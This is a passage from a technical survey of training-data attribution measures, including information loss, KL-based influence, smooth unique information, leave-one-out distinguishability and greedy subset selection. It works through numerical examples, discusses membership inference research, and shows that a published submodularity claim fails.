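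This setting can reverse a ranking. Suppose the latent prediction is the sum of two independent parts with prior variances 0.6 and 0.4. Two identical training examples inform the model about the larger part, and a single example informs it about the smaller part. All three features have unit length. The information losses from removing one example are:

| Observation noise $\sigma^2$ | One of the identical pair | The single example |
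|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0030 nats | 0.0020 nats |
| 0.01 | 0.18 nats | 2.03 nats |

At the high noise level, one reading barely reduces the need for another, so the example more similar to the query ranks first even though it has a copy. At the low noise level, a single reading is almost conclusive, so either member of the pair can replace the other. The single example has no substitute and scores more than ten times as high as either of them. Scores differ by a factor of up to a thousand between the two rows, so a score in nats can be interpreted only if the noise level is also given.

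## Other ways to measure the information in a training example

Information loss gives a withheld example the same credit whatever its label. An older information-theoretic measure from statistics does depend on the label. *A Predictive View of the Detection and Characterization of Influential Observations* (Johnson and Geisser, 1983) uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare a regression model's predictions before and after deleting cases. *Estimative influence measures for the multivariate general linear model* (Geisser and Johnson, 1985) extends the approach to models with several outcomes, and *Assessing the predictive influence of cases in a state space process* (Cavanaugh and Johnson, 1999) applies it to time series.

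### The divergence between two predictions

The Kullback–Leibler divergence from a density $p$ to a density $q$ is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \int p(f) \ln \frac{p(f)}{q(f)}\, df.$$

It is zero only when the two distributions are the same, and swapping $p$ and $q$ usually changes its value. Let $p$ be the distribution of the latent prediction given all the data, with mean $m$ and variance $v$. Let $q$ be its distribution without the subset $S$, with mean $m_{\setminus S}$ and variance $v_{\setminus S}$. If both are Gaussian, then

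$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \tfrac{1}{2} \ln \frac{v_{\setminus S}}{v} + \tfrac{1}{2} \left( \frac{v + (m - m_{\setminus S})^2}{v_{\setminus S}} - 1 \right).$$

The first term is the information loss. The second depends on the labels in $S$, because they determine how far the prediction shifts.

This second term averages to zero when the labels in $S$ are drawn from the predictive distribution of a model trained on the other data. Over such labels, the shift in the prediction has mean zero and variance $v_{\setminus S} - v$. Substituting that variance for the squared shift makes the bracket zero. Information loss is therefore the average divergence over these labels, and the divergence for the actual labels can be higher or lower.

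In the two-example model of the previous section, the variance is $1/3$ with both examples and $1/2$ with one. If the second label is 1, like the first, it moves the prediction from $1/2$ to $2/3$ and the divergence is 0.064 nats. If it is $-1$, the prediction moves to 0 and the divergence is 0.286 nats. The information loss is 0.203 nats in both cases. (These figures are calculated from the formula, not quoted from a paper.)

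For a single example, the relation between the two measures takes a simple form. Let $L$ be its information loss, and let $t$ be the distance between its label and the model's prediction of that label from the other data, in standard deviations. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = L + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - e^{-2L}\right)\left(t^2 - 1\right).$$

The divergence equals the information loss when the label is exactly one standard deviation from its expected value. The two measures rank examples with equally surprising labels in the same order.

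The information loss and the divergence differ for mislabelled data, where labels are more surprising than the model expects. In the earlier case, ten examples have the query's features, nine with the label 1 and one with the wrong label $-1$. All ten have an information loss of 0.048 nats, but the divergence is 0.151 nats for the wrong label and 0.006 for each of the others, about 25 times as large. However, the divergence has no sign, so it measures how far the label moved the prediction but not whether the prediction improved.

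#### Leverage and influence

Plummer (2025), in *Bayesian Measures of Leverage and Influence*, describes a similar distinction in regression terms. An observation's influence depends on its outcome, while its leverage depends directly only on its inputs. Plummer starts from a Bayesian version of leverage that averages a divergence over the outcomes the model predicts for a new observation at the same input. Information loss uses the same kind of average, but withholds an existing example instead of adding a new one. In Plummer's terms, information loss measures leverage at the query, and Johnson and Geisser's divergence measures influence.

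An analyst can learn more from leverage and influence together than from either alone. Plummer fitted a regression to measurements of 2,835 abalone, a shellfish, to predict an animal's meat weight from its dimensions, total weight and sex. Two animals had unusually high leverage and influence. One had a recorded height of 226 and a length of only 91, and the other had a height of 3 and a length of 127. Both heights are probably data errors. A third animal did not stand out on either measure but had a high ratio of influence to leverage. Meat made up 17% of its weight, compared with a median of 43%. A measure that ignores outcomes, such as information loss, could flag the two strange heights but not the unusually low meat weight.

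### Smooth unique information

In *Estimating Informativeness of Samples with Smooth Unique Information*, Harutyunyan, Achille and colleagues (2021) apply the comparison with and without an example to neural networks. They ask how much information one example adds to the trained weights, given the rest of the data. Computing this exactly requires the distribution of the weights averaged over every example that could have taken that example's place, which would take many training runs. They instead use an upper bound, the divergence between the weights' distributions after training with and without the example. The bound can be loose, and in a toy linear problem with 40 points in each of two classes, it was about 3.0 when the exact value was about 1.3.

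Ordinary training creates a further difficulty. With a fixed random seed, each dataset leads to a single set of weights instead of a spread of possible weights. Two single points have no overlap, so the divergence between them is infinite even if they are very close. Harutyunyan and colleagues avoid this by adding Gaussian noise with the same covariance $\Sigma$ to both sets of weights, which they call smoothing. For an example $x$ the divergence is then

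$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(\hat\theta - \hat\theta_{\setminus x})^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\hat\theta - \hat\theta_{\setminus x}),$$

the squared distance between the two solutions, measured on a scale that the noise sets.

A large change in the weights may make little difference to the network's outputs. Harutyunyan and colleagues therefore define a second version, in function space, that adds noise of variance $\tau^2$ to the outputs instead. It equals

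$$\frac{1}{2\tau^2}\, \mathbb{E}_{x'} \left\| f_{\hat\theta}(x') - f_{\hat\theta_{\setminus x}}(x') \right\|^2,$$

where the average runs over new inputs $x'$. To first order, this is the weight-space score with a particular choice of $\Sigma$, the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly each direction in weight space affects the outputs. The function-space version therefore discounts changes to weights that the network hardly uses.

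Both versions add equal noise to the two sides of the comparison, so the variance terms in the Gaussian divergence cancel and only the shift remains. Information loss depends on the ratio of variances and not on the shift. The two measures are therefore complementary, although both describe the information that only one example supplies. In the two-example model, with an output noise variance of 1, the function-space score at the query is 0.014 if the second label is 1 and 0.125 if it is $-1$. Changing $\tau^2$ multiplies every score by the same factor and does not affect the ranking, whereas changing the observation noise in information loss can reverse a ranking.

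#### The linearised network

Harutyunyan and colleagues avoid retraining for every example by replacing the network with a linearised one, whose outputs change from their initial values in proportion to the change in the weights. The linearised network can still be a complicated function of its inputs. With a squared-error loss, formulas give its weights and outputs after any amount of training, with or without a given example. The scores require neither a trained network nor the assumption that training has converged.

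The approximation works well for some networks and fails for others. On tasks with 1,000 training images, Harutyunyan and colleagues retrained networks with one image left out at a time and measured how much the predictions changed. The table gives the correlation between the actual and estimated changes for networks trained without regularisation.

| Network and task | Linearised network | Influence functions |
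|---|---|---|
| Wide network with one hidden layer, digits 4 and 9 | 0.993 | 0.920 |
| Small convolutional network, same digits, trained from scratch | 0.033 | 0.647 |
| Same convolutional network, pretrained on letters | 0.875 | 0.770 |
| Pretrained ResNet-18, cats and dogs | 0.877 | 0.530 |
| Pretrained ResNet-50, cats and dogs | 0.895 | 0.715 |

Linearisation works only if the weights stay near their starting values. Very wide networks and pretrained networks tend to meet that condition, but the small convolutional network trained from scratch did not. Where the method worked, it was usually more accurate than influence functions, and it was about 30 times faster in these experiments.

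#### Which examples score highly

Harutyunyan and colleagues expected mislabelled examples to carry more unique information, because a network has to learn particular features of such an example to fit its label. They added 10% random label noise to three tasks with 1,000 examples each: telling handwritten 4s from 9s, telling cats from dogs, and identifying cassava plant diseases. They averaged the change in outputs over validation images, which kept their correct labels. In all three tasks, the mislabelled examples had much higher function-space scores on average. They present the results as histograms and give no detection rate, so the experiment doesn't establish how reliably the score identifies an individual mislabelled example.

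A high score can have other causes too. One classifier was trained to separate pets from deer, and its pet class included 4,000 dog images but only 200 cat images. The cat images scored higher on average than the dog images. Deleting the top-scoring examples as errors could therefore remove the only examples of a rare group. Adversarial images, which are slightly altered to fool a network, also scored higher than normal ones.

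Harutyunyan and colleagues also removed training examples from the digits task in order of score. Removing the least informative ones had little effect on accuracy at first. When they removed many examples, accuracy fell much less if they recalculated the scores after each 5%, because deleting one of two similar images makes the other more informative. But beyond 80%, removing the least informative examples lowered accuracy more than removing the most informative ones. It left a small training set with many outliers, while removing the most informative examples left mostly typical images. A high individual score therefore doesn't guarantee that an example belongs in a good small training set.

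### Leave-one-out distinguishability

Smooth unique information adds equal noise by design, so it cannot measure a change in a prediction's uncertainty. *Leave-one-out Distinguishability in Machine Learning* (Ye, Borovykh and colleagues, 2023) measures both the shift in a prediction and the change in its variance. It defines leave-one-out distinguishability as the distance between the distributions of a model's predictions with and without some training data, where the randomness comes from the training algorithm. It mainly uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence as the distance.

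Estimating these distributions directly would take many training runs. Ye and colleagues instead use a Gaussian process whose kernel comes from an infinitely wide network with random initial weights. The regression formulas from the background section then give the means and variances. In one comparison, the calculation took 40 minutes of GPU time, while retraining networks took 100 hours.

Ye and colleagues take the divergence in the opposite direction, from the prediction without the data to the prediction with it. This gives a larger value when the additional data reduce the variance, but its average over the predicted labels isn't the information loss. The next table applies each formula to the second label in the two-example model. Its last column averages over the model's predictive distribution for that label, given the first.

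| Measure at the query (nats) | Label is 1 | Label is $-1$ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information loss | 0.203 | 0.203 | 0.203 |
| Divergence, full data to reduced data | 0.064 | 0.286 | 0.203 |
| Divergence, reduced data to full data | 0.089 | 0.422 | 0.297 |
| Function-space unique information, $\tau^2 = 1$ | 0.014 | 0.125 | 0.083 |

#### Memorisation and leakage

A common definition of memorisation is the drop in the probability of an example's correct label when the model is trained without that example. This is a leave-one-out comparison in which the training example is also the query, and it measures only the shift in the average outcome. Ye and colleagues' Gaussian process estimate of this shift correlated better with actual differences between retrained networks than influence functions or TracIn did.

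Leakage is what an outsider can learn about the training data from a model's predictions. In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to work out whether a particular record was in the training set. A change in either the average or the variance of the predictions can reveal this. For example, suppose the average prediction is the same with or without a record, but predictions vary widely without it and hardly at all with it. A prediction very close to the average then suggests that the record was present.

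Ye and colleagues tested the importance of variance with 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and 200 choices of one additional image, some of them random pixels. The full divergence closely tracked the attack's success, but the shift alone did not, and the attacker easily detected some images with a small shift. This is the best evidence among these studies that a change in variance carries information that a measure of the average misses. It supports including the variance in a score. It does not support leaving out the shift, as information loss does, because Ye and colleagues did not test the variance term on its own.

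They also looked for the query that reveals the most about a given training example. They proved that, under mild conditions on the kernel, the example's own input is a stationary point of the divergence, so a tiny change to the query has no first-order effect. In experiments with the Gaussian process, the divergence was also largest there. This holds more generally because, with a fixed kernel, adding an example changes the distribution over functions only through the function's value at that example's input. By the data-processing inequality, no other output can then have a larger divergence than that value. The same limit applies to information loss, so an example never scores higher for another query than for its own input.

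Trained networks followed the pattern approximately. Ye and colleagues moved 70 training images in random directions, by up to 50 units of pixel brightness, and recorded which change made the attack work best. For the Gaussian process, the attack always worked best with no change. For the networks, the best change was $-2.4$ on average, with a standard deviation of 6.0.

An attacker can use the same principle to reconstruct data. Ye and colleagues started from a random image and adjusted it to increase the divergence, and they usually arrived at an image that closely resembled the missing training example. The attacker needs unusually good access for this, namely the distributions of predictions with and without the example. Still, the attack shows that a score designed for attribution can also expose the data it describes.

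### Values for a query and values for a dataset

Information loss and leave-one-out distinguishability apply to a chosen query, while the function-space score of Harutyunyan and colleagues averages over many inputs. An example can therefore score high on one kind of measure and low on the other. The rare cat photographs were valuable to the pet classifier as a whole, but they may not have affected its answer for a particular deer.

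Pointwise mutual information offers a way to value a whole dataset. It compares the probability that a Bayesian model assigns to a set of test labels $y_T$ before and after learning from the training labels $y_D$:

$$\mathrm{pmi}(y_D; y_T) = \ln \frac{p(y_T \mid y_D)}{p(y_T)}.$$

The word "pointwise" means that the score uses the actual labels, without averaging over possible ones, so it can be negative. Suppose the test set for the two-example model is one label of 1 at the query. The first training label alone has a value of 0.311 nats. Adding a second label of 1 raises the total to 0.411, but adding a label of $-1$ lowers it to 0.078. This score can therefore be used to identify the misleading label as harmful, which neither information loss nor the divergence can do. However, it requires reliable test labels.

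Information loss doesn't divide a dataset's total value among its members, because the individual losses may not add up to the total. The two training examples together provide $\frac{1}{2}\ln 3 \approx 0.549$ nats of information about the latent prediction. Each has an information loss of 0.203 nats, and the two losses add up to only 0.405. Either example could supply the remaining 0.144 nats, so removing just one doesn't lose them. If the labels had no noise, both examples would have an information loss of zero, even though removing both would lose everything the model knows about the query.

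The Shapley value, from game theory, divides this overlap among the examples. It averages the value an example adds over every order in which the examples could arrive. In this case, an example adds 0.347 nats when it comes first and 0.203 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.275, half the total. The shares always add up to the value of the whole, which makes the Shapley value attractive for payments. *Collaborative Machine Learning with Incentive-Aware Model Rewards* (Sim et al., 2020) proposed a version for organisations that pool their data, using information about the model's parameters instead of about one prediction.

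The Shapley value assigns each contributor a fair share of the credit, whereas a leave-one-out score measures what would happen if one contributor withdrew. Harutyunyan and colleagues suggest averaging unique information over random subsets of the data, as with Shapley values, because their own score gives typical examples too little credit. The exact average covers every subset, so the amount of computation rises steeply with the size of the dataset.

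### Posterior uncertainty and training randomness

Leave-one-out distinguishability is defined in terms of the randomness of training, but it is calculated from the posterior distribution of a Gaussian process, which describes a different kind of variation. Training randomness makes repeated runs disagree, whereas posterior uncertainty reflects how many functions remain plausible given the data and the prior.

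The loss in regularised linear regression has a single minimum, so every run that reaches it makes the same predictions and training randomness is zero. The posterior variance can still be large if there are few data.

Neural networks vary between training runs, and so do their attribution scores. When Harutyunyan and colleagues changed only the random starting weights of the final layer of a pretrained ResNet-18, the correlation between the two sets of function-space scores was 0.36. The correlation between scores from a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121, which have quite different architectures, was about 0.45.

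In *A Bayesian Approach to Analysing Training Data Attribution in Deep Learning*, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) treated the trained model as a random draw and measured how attribution scores varied with the initial weights and the composition of training batches. The effect of one training example was often smaller than this noise. Pairs of training and test examples with a consistent effect were rare, and Nguyen and colleagues advise trusting attributions only for such pairs. They treat the spread between runs as noise, whereas the distributional approach of Mlodozeniec and colleagues, described in the background section, counts a change in that spread as an effect worth attributing.

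Information loss measures neither of these directly, but Ye and colleagues offer some evidence linking a Gaussian process to retrained networks. The success of membership attacks on the Gaussian process correlated strongly with their success on trained networks. However, the networks were fully connected and trained on small image datasets, the kernel came from random initial weights, and attack success depends on both the shift and the variance. The result is encouraging for Gaussian process surrogates in general, but it doesn't test whether the variance under Tailor and colleagues' kernel follows the spread of retrained networks.

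## Information gain and the choice of a subset

To compute the information loss of a single subset, the surrogate has to condition on almost the entire training set. Finding the subset with the highest loss also means searching a vast number of combinations. Tailor and colleagues therefore introduce a second score, information gain. It measures how far the entropy of the latent prediction falls when the surrogate learns from $S$ alone:

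$$\mathcal{I}_{\mathrm{IG}}(S; x_*) = \mathcal{H}[f_*] - \mathcal{H}[f_* \mid S] = \tfrac{1}{2} \ln \frac{k_{**}}{v(S)}.$$

The calculation uses only the query and the examples in $S$, although the features still come from a network trained on all of $D$.

A high gain means that $S$ alone would remove much of the uncertainty about the prediction, so gain suits someone who wants a short list of examples that support it. A high loss means that the other data could not make up for the absence of $S$, so loss suits someone who wants to know which examples are necessary for the prediction.

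For a single example $x$, the gain is

$$\mathcal{I}_{\mathrm{IG}}(\{x\}; x_*) = -\tfrac{1}{2} \ln \left( 1 - \frac{k(x, x_*)^2}{k_{**}\,(k(x,x) + \sigma^2)} \right).$$

This formula's measure of similarity depends on the noise setting $\sigma^2$. When $\sigma^2$ is much smaller than $k(x,x)$, the formula ranks examples by the squared cosine of the angle between their tangent features and the query's. When $\sigma^2$ is much larger, it ranks them by the squared inner product of those features, which favours examples with long feature vectors.

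### Shared and unique information

Rewriting the earlier chain rule for mutual information in terms of gain links the two scores:

$$\mathcal{I}_{\mathrm{IL}}(S; x_*) = \mathcal{I}_{\mathrm{IG}}(D; x_*) - \mathcal{I}_{\mathrm{IG}}(D \setminus S; x_*).$$

Gain includes information that $S$ shares with other examples, whereas loss includes only what the others cannot supply without $S$. The two scores are equal when $S$ is the whole training set.

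The model with two examples that share the query's features shows how far apart they can be. All values are in nats.

| | Noise variance 1 | Noise variance 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from one example | 0.347 | 2.308 |
| Gain from both | 0.549 | 2.652 |
| Loss from removing one | 0.203 | 0.344 |
| Loss from removing both | 0.549 | 2.652 |

The two examples share about 1.96 nats when the noise variance is 0.01, compared with 0.144 nats when it is 1. Each example's gain includes all of the shared information, but its loss includes none of it.

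#### Different best subsets

The scores can also disagree about which subset is best. In an earlier example, the latent prediction was the sum of two independent parts with prior variances of 0.6 and 0.4. Two identical training examples carried information about the part with the larger variance, and a single example carried information about the other. The table gives every subset's scores in nats.

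| Subset | Gain, $\sigma^2 = 0.01$ | Loss, $\sigma^2 = 0.01$ | Gain, $\sigma^2 = 100$ | Loss, $\sigma^2 = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of the identical pair | 0.451 | 0.177 | 0.00298 | 0.00295 |
| The single example | 0.252 | 2.030 | 0.00198 | 0.00201 |
| Both of the pair | 0.454 | 2.233 | 0.00592 | 0.00594 |
| One of the pair and the single example | 2.308 | 2.034 | 0.00498 | 0.00495 |
| All three | 2.485 | 2.485 | 0.00793 | 0.00793 |

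At the low noise level, the best pair by gain is one copy and the single example, because they cover both parts of the prediction. The best pair by loss is the two copies, because removing both leaves the larger part unknown. Tailor and colleagues describe their criterion as promoting diversity, which in this example is true of gain but not of loss.

Someone who wants to change a prediction may need to remove both copies, so this is not a fault in loss.

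At the high noise level, the columns for gain and loss are almost the same, and the two copies are now the better choice under both scores.

### The high-noise lemma

Tailor and colleagues justify the move from loss to gain with a lemma about this convergence. For a fixed query and a fixed subset size $M$, as $\sigma^2$ grows,

$$\mathcal{I}_{\mathrm{IG}}(S; x_*) = \frac{\|\mathbf{k}_{S*}\|^2}{2 k_{**} \sigma^2} + O(\sigma^{-4}), \qquad \mathcal{I}_{\mathrm{IL}}(S; x_*) = \frac{\|\mathbf{k}_{S*}\|^2}{2 k_{**} \sigma^2} + O(\sigma^{-4}).$$

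The numerator is the sum of the squared kernel values between the query and each example in $S$. The $O(\sigma^{-4})$ term is a remainder that shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sigma^4$.

The proof for gain starts from the matrix $\mathbf{K}_S + \sigma^2 \mathbf{I}$ in the variance formula. When $\sigma^2$ is large, the noise term dominates and the inverse is close to $\mathbf{I}/\sigma^2$. Substituting this gives

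$$v(S) \approx k_{**} - \frac{\|\mathbf{k}_{S*}\|^2}{\sigma^2},$$

and the approximation $\ln(1+u) \approx u$ for small $u$ then gives the first result. For loss, Tailor and colleagues apply the same expansion to their formula for the variance after a removal. The identity above offers a shorter route. The leading term of the gain is a sum over examples, so subtracting the sum for $D \setminus S$ from the sum for $D$ leaves exactly the terms for $S$.

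By the same lemma, if one subset of size $M$ has the largest sum of squared kernel values, both scores select it once the noise is high enough. The required noise grows as the gap between the largest and second-largest sums narrows.

Using two classes of CIFAR-10 and a small fully connected network, Tailor and colleagues measured how much of the information loss they could recover by selecting subsets with gain. They compared these subsets with ones that a greedy search had selected for loss, because finding the true best subsets was infeasible. The share recovered approached 100% once $\sigma^2$ reached 10,000.

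The lemma has two consequences that Tailor and colleagues do not discuss. The first is that the preference for diverse subsets fades where the lemma applies. The leading term is additive, so it has the same near-duplicate problem as an influence score. This is why gain switches to the two copies at $\sigma^2 = 100$ in the table, where the formula gives 0.0060 nats for the copies and 0.0050 for the mixed pair. Gain can stand in for loss at high noise or favour diverse subsets at lower noise, but the lemma doesn't support both claims at the same noise level.

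The other consequence is that the noise level $\sigma^2$ required for loss can grow with the dataset. The expansion of an inverse matrix converges only if $\sigma^2$ exceeds the largest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix. For gain, the matrix covers only the $M$ examples in $S$, so this eigenvalue is at most $M$ times the largest value of $k(x,x)$. For loss, the matrix covers the full training set, and its largest eigenvalue is at least $N$ times the average kernel value over all pairs of training examples, including each example paired with itself. If that average stays above zero as the dataset grows, the required $\sigma^2$ grows in proportion to $N$.

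As an extreme case, suppose 50,000 examples all have the same features as the query, with prior variance 1 and $\sigma^2 = 10{,}000$. The gain from one example is 0.00005 nats, consistent with the lemma. The loss from removing one is only 0.0000083 nats, about one sixth as large, because 49,999 copies remain. A noise variance of 10,000 is very high relative to one example but not relative to the whole dataset. The agreement at that noise level in the two-class experiment may therefore not carry over to larger datasets or to features on a different scale.

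### Choosing examples one at a time

Tailor and colleagues build subsets for both scores by greedy selection. Let $A$ be the set of examples chosen so far. Two quantities, both conditional on $A$, determine how much a candidate $x$ would add to the gain. They are the covariance between $f(x)$ and the latent prediction, and the variance of $f(x)$:

$$c_A(x) = k(x, x_*) - \mathbf{k}_{Ax}^\top (\mathbf{K}_A + \sigma^2 \mathbf{I})^{-1} \mathbf{k}_{A*},$$

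$$v_A(x) = k(x, x) - \mathbf{k}_{Ax}^\top (\mathbf{K}_A + \sigma^2 \mathbf{I})^{-1} \mathbf{k}_{Ax}.$$

Here $\mathbf{k}_{Ax}$ is the column of kernel values between the examples in $A$ and the candidate. The paper's main text has $\mathbf{k}_{A*}$ on both sides of the inverse in the first formula, but this appears to be a misprint, since the appendix derives the version above. An implementation of the printed version would subtract the same amount from every candidate's kernel value, so it would not penalise copies of examples already in $A$.

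The candidate's label has variance $\sigma^2 + v_A(x)$, and learning it lowers the variance of the latent prediction by the squared covariance divided by that variance. The greedy rule for gain therefore picks

$$\arg\max_{x \in D \setminus A} \frac{c_A(x)^2}{\sigma^2 + v_A(x)}.$$

For loss, $A$ holds the examples already withheld, and $R = D \setminus A$ holds those still in the data. The rule picks the example whose removal raises the variance most:

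$$\arg\max_{x \in R} \frac{c_R(x)^2}{\sigma^2 - v_R(x)}.$$

The sign in the denominator changes because the candidate's label is already part of $R$.

The two rules treat copies in opposite ways. In the two-example model with a noise variance of 1, the covariance between an example and the prediction is 1 before the surrogate has any data. It falls to 1/2 once the surrogate has learned from the other copy, so the greedy rule for gain becomes less likely to choose the second copy. Under the rule for loss, the covariance starts at 1/3, with both copies in the data, and rises to 1/2 when one is removed, so the rule becomes more likely to withhold the other.

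However, the rule for loss may never start removing a group of copies, because removing the first copy loses so little information. In the three-example table at $\sigma^2 = 0.01$, the rule first withholds the single example, which loses 2.030 nats, and then one of the two copies, which brings the total to 2.034. Withholding both copies would have lost 2.233 nats. The shortfall is larger if the two parts of the prediction have variances of 0.99 and 0.01. The greedy search then loses 0.686 nats, while withholding both copies would lose 2.642.

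### Diminishing returns

A greedy search comes with a guarantee if the score has diminishing returns, a property known as submodularity. A score $F$ is submodular if an example never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller set inside it:

$$F(A \cup \{x\}) - F(A) \;\geq\; F(B \cup \{x\}) - F(B) \quad \text{whenever } A \subseteq B \text{ and } x \notin B.$$

Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978 that if a submodular score is zero for the empty set and never falls as the set grows, greedy selection achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible score for a set of the same size.

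Tailor and colleagues acknowledge that information loss is not submodular. The two-example model confirms this, because the first removal loses 0.203 nats and the second loses a further 0.347. They state that information gain is submodular and has the 63% guarantee, which is one of their main reasons for preferring it. They give no proof, and the claim is false in general.

Two training examples are enough for a counterexample. Let the query have features $(1, 0)$ and the examples have features $(1, 1)$ and $(0, 1)$. The kernel is the inner product of the features, and the noise variance is 1.

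| Training data | Variance at the query | Gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| $(0,1)$ | 1 | 0 |
| $(1,1)$ | 0.667 | 0.203 |
| Both | 0.6 | 0.255 |

On its own, the example $(0, 1)$ adds nothing. After $(1, 1)$, it adds 0.053 nats, so its contribution increases as the set grows.

Weighing a parcel inside a crate of unknown weight shows why this happens. The weight of the empty crate alone reveals nothing about the parcel, but subtracting it from the combined weight gives the parcel's weight. Statisticians call a variable a suppressor if it improves a prediction by accounting for irrelevant variation in another variable. In image classification, a photograph of an empty forest could act as a suppressor for a photograph of a deer in a forest.

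The counterexample also shows that loss can exceed gain. When both examples are in the training set, $(0, 1)$ has a gain of zero but a loss of 0.053 nats, because loss includes information that an example supplies only in combination with others. Gain minus loss is the information that $S$ shares with the other data minus the information available only from combining $S$ with that data.

The problem also arises with smooth kernels, without specially chosen features. *An Improved Greedy Algorithm for Subset Selection in Linear Estimation* (Dutta, Wilde and Smith, 2022) studies where to take measurements, such as soil samples in a field. It gives a counterexample with a standard smooth kernel, in which the correlation between two locations falls steadily with distance. The query is at 0, and the prior and noise variances are 1. A measurement at 0.6892 reduces the variance by 0.1021 (about 0.0808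 nats) if there is already one at 0.6784, and by 0.1025 (about 0.0813 nats) if there is also one at 1.4869. The second reduction is larger, so the property fails, though only by a tiny amount.

#### The effect of the logarithm

Information gain can violate diminishing returns even without suppressors. In the three-example table, at $\sigma^2 = 0.01$, the single example has a gain of 0.252 nats on its own but adds 1.857 nats after one of the identical pair. It lowers the variance by 0.396 in both cases, from 1 to 0.604 when it comes first and from 0.406 to 0.0099 when it comes second. The second drop is proportionally much larger, and the gain depends on the proportional change because entropy depends on the logarithm of the variance.

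*Learning with Submodular Functions* (Bach, 2013) gives the exact condition for variance reduction to be submodular. No example may act as a suppressor for another, whichever examples are already in the subset. In the notation of the greedy rule, $c_A(x)^2 / (\sigma^2 + v_A(x))$ must never rise as $A$ grows. Bach calls this condition rather strong. Information gain is submodular only under a stronger condition, because the same quantity must not rise even after division by $v(A)$, which falls as $A$ grows. Every counterexample for variance reduction is therefore also a counterexample for information gain, but the reverse does not hold.

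#### Information about the whole function

Diminishing returns do hold for a closely related score, the information that $S$ carries about the whole function instead of about its value at one query. Bach proves this for the weights of a Bayesian linear model, to which a Gaussian process with tangent features is equivalent. The score is

$$I(f; y_S) = \tfrac{1}{2} \ln \det \left( \mathbf{I} + \sigma^{-2} \mathbf{K}_S \right).$$

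The information gained by adding an example $x$ to $S$ cannot increase as $S$ grows. This gain is $\mathcal{H}[y_x \mid y_S]$, the entropy of the example's label given the labels in $S$, minus the entropy of the noise. The first term cannot increase because conditioning on more data never raises the entropy of a Gaussian variable. The second term is constant because only noise remains in a label once the function is known.

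For a single query, the increase is instead

$$\mathcal{H}[y_x \mid y_S] - \mathcal{H}[y_x \mid y_S, f_*].$$

Knowing $f_*$ doesn't determine the function at other inputs, so the second term can also fall as $S$ grows. If the second term falls faster than the first, the example adds more to the larger set. In the counterexample, $(0, 1)$ carries 0.347 nats about the whole function on its own and 0.255 nats after $(1, 1)$, so its contribution diminishes as it should. But most of that information is about a part of the function that the query does not involve.

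Active learning often measures information about the parameters, whereas Tailor and colleagues measure it at the query. That change makes the score relevant to one prediction, but the general proof of submodularity no longer applies. Going back to measuring information about the whole function would not solve the attribution problem, because it would select the same subset for every query.

However, if the training labels are independent of one another once $f_*$ is known, the second term is constant as $S$ grows, and gain at the query is submodular. The two-example model satisfies this condition because all its inputs have the same features, but real training sets generally do not.

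### How badly a greedy search can fail

Without submodularity, the 63% guarantee does not apply, and a greedy search can do much worse. Suppose someone wants to know a parcel's weight and has time for two weighings. They can weigh the parcel in a crate, the empty crate, or the parcel in a bag. The initial variances are 1 for the parcel, 9 for the crate and 4 for the bag, and the scale's noise variance is 0.01.

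The greedy rule first picks the reading of the parcel in the bag, because the bag's weight is less uncertain than the crate's. It then adds the reading of the parcel in the crate, for a total gain of 0.154 nats. The best pair is the readings of the parcel in the crate and the empty crate, because subtracting one from the other gives the parcel's weight almost exactly. That pair gains 1.966 nats, and the greedy pair achieves less than 8% of that.

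With a noise variance of 100, the greedy pair is the best pair, because both readings are so imprecise that subtracting one from the other helps little.

#### The submodularity ratio

Das and Kempe (2011), in *Submodular meets Spectral*, provide a guarantee that remains valid in cases like these. They study the problem of choosing $k$ variables that best predict another variable by linear regression, and they measure success by $R^2$, the share of variance explained. In the notation used here,

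$$R^2(S) = \frac{k_{**} - v(S)}{k_{**}}, \qquad \mathcal{I}_{\mathrm{IG}}(S; x_*) = -\tfrac{1}{2} \ln \left( 1 - R^2(S) \right).$$

Information gain rises whenever $R^2$ rises, so a greedy search picks the same examples whichever of the two it maximizes. Das and Kempe's results for greedy regression therefore apply to greedy selection by information gain, as long as one measures success by variance.

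Their guarantee depends on the submodularity ratio $\gamma$, which compares what examples add separately with what they add together:

$$\gamma = \min_{L,\, S} \frac{\sum_{x \in S} \left[ R^2(L \cup \{x\}) - R^2(L) \right]}{R^2(L \cup S) - R^2(L)}.$$

The minimum is over every subset $L$ of the greedy selection and every set $S$ of up to $k$ other examples. If the ratio is at least 1 for all such sets, $R^2$ is submodular. In the counterexample with features $(1, 1)$ and $(0, 1)$, the separate values of $R^2$ are 1/3 and 0 and the joint value is 0.4, so the ratio is 0.83. Das and Kempe prove that a greedy search achieves at least $1 - e^{-\gamma}$ of the best possible $R^2$, which is the usual 63% guarantee when $\gamma = 1$.

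They also show that $\gamma$ is at least as large as the smallest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix of the observed variables. For attribution, these variables are noisy labels, and the noise keeps the eigenvalue above zero. If $k_{\max}$ is the largest value of $k(x,x)$ in the training set, it follows that

$$\gamma \geq \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + k_{\max}}.$$

This bound improves as the noise grows and does not weaken as the dataset gets larger. For features of unit length, it guarantees only 1% of the best $R^2$ at $\sigma^2 = 0.01$, but 39% at $\sigma^2 = 1$ and nearly 63% at $\sigma^2 = 100$.

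Converting a guarantee for $R^2$ to nats weakens it. Suppose the best subset explains 98% of the variance, which is a gain of 1.96 nats. A greedy subset with 63% of that $R^2$ explains 62% of the variance, but its gain is only 0.48 nats, about a quarter of the best. The two measures are nearly proportional when $R^2$ is small, so the conversion weakens the guarantee only slightly when noise is high.

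In *Guarantees for Greedy Maximization of Non-submodular Functions with Applications*, Bian, Buhmann and colleagues (2017) warn about a similar conversion in the opposite direction. They point out that the greedy guarantee for their submodular log-determinant doesn't carry over to the determinant itself.

Bian and colleagues also refine the guarantee by adding a second quantity, the curvature $\alpha$. It measures how much an example's contribution can shrink as other examples join the set, from 0 for no shrinkage to 1 for complete loss. The guarantee becomes

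$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\left(1 - e^{-\alpha\gamma}\right).$$

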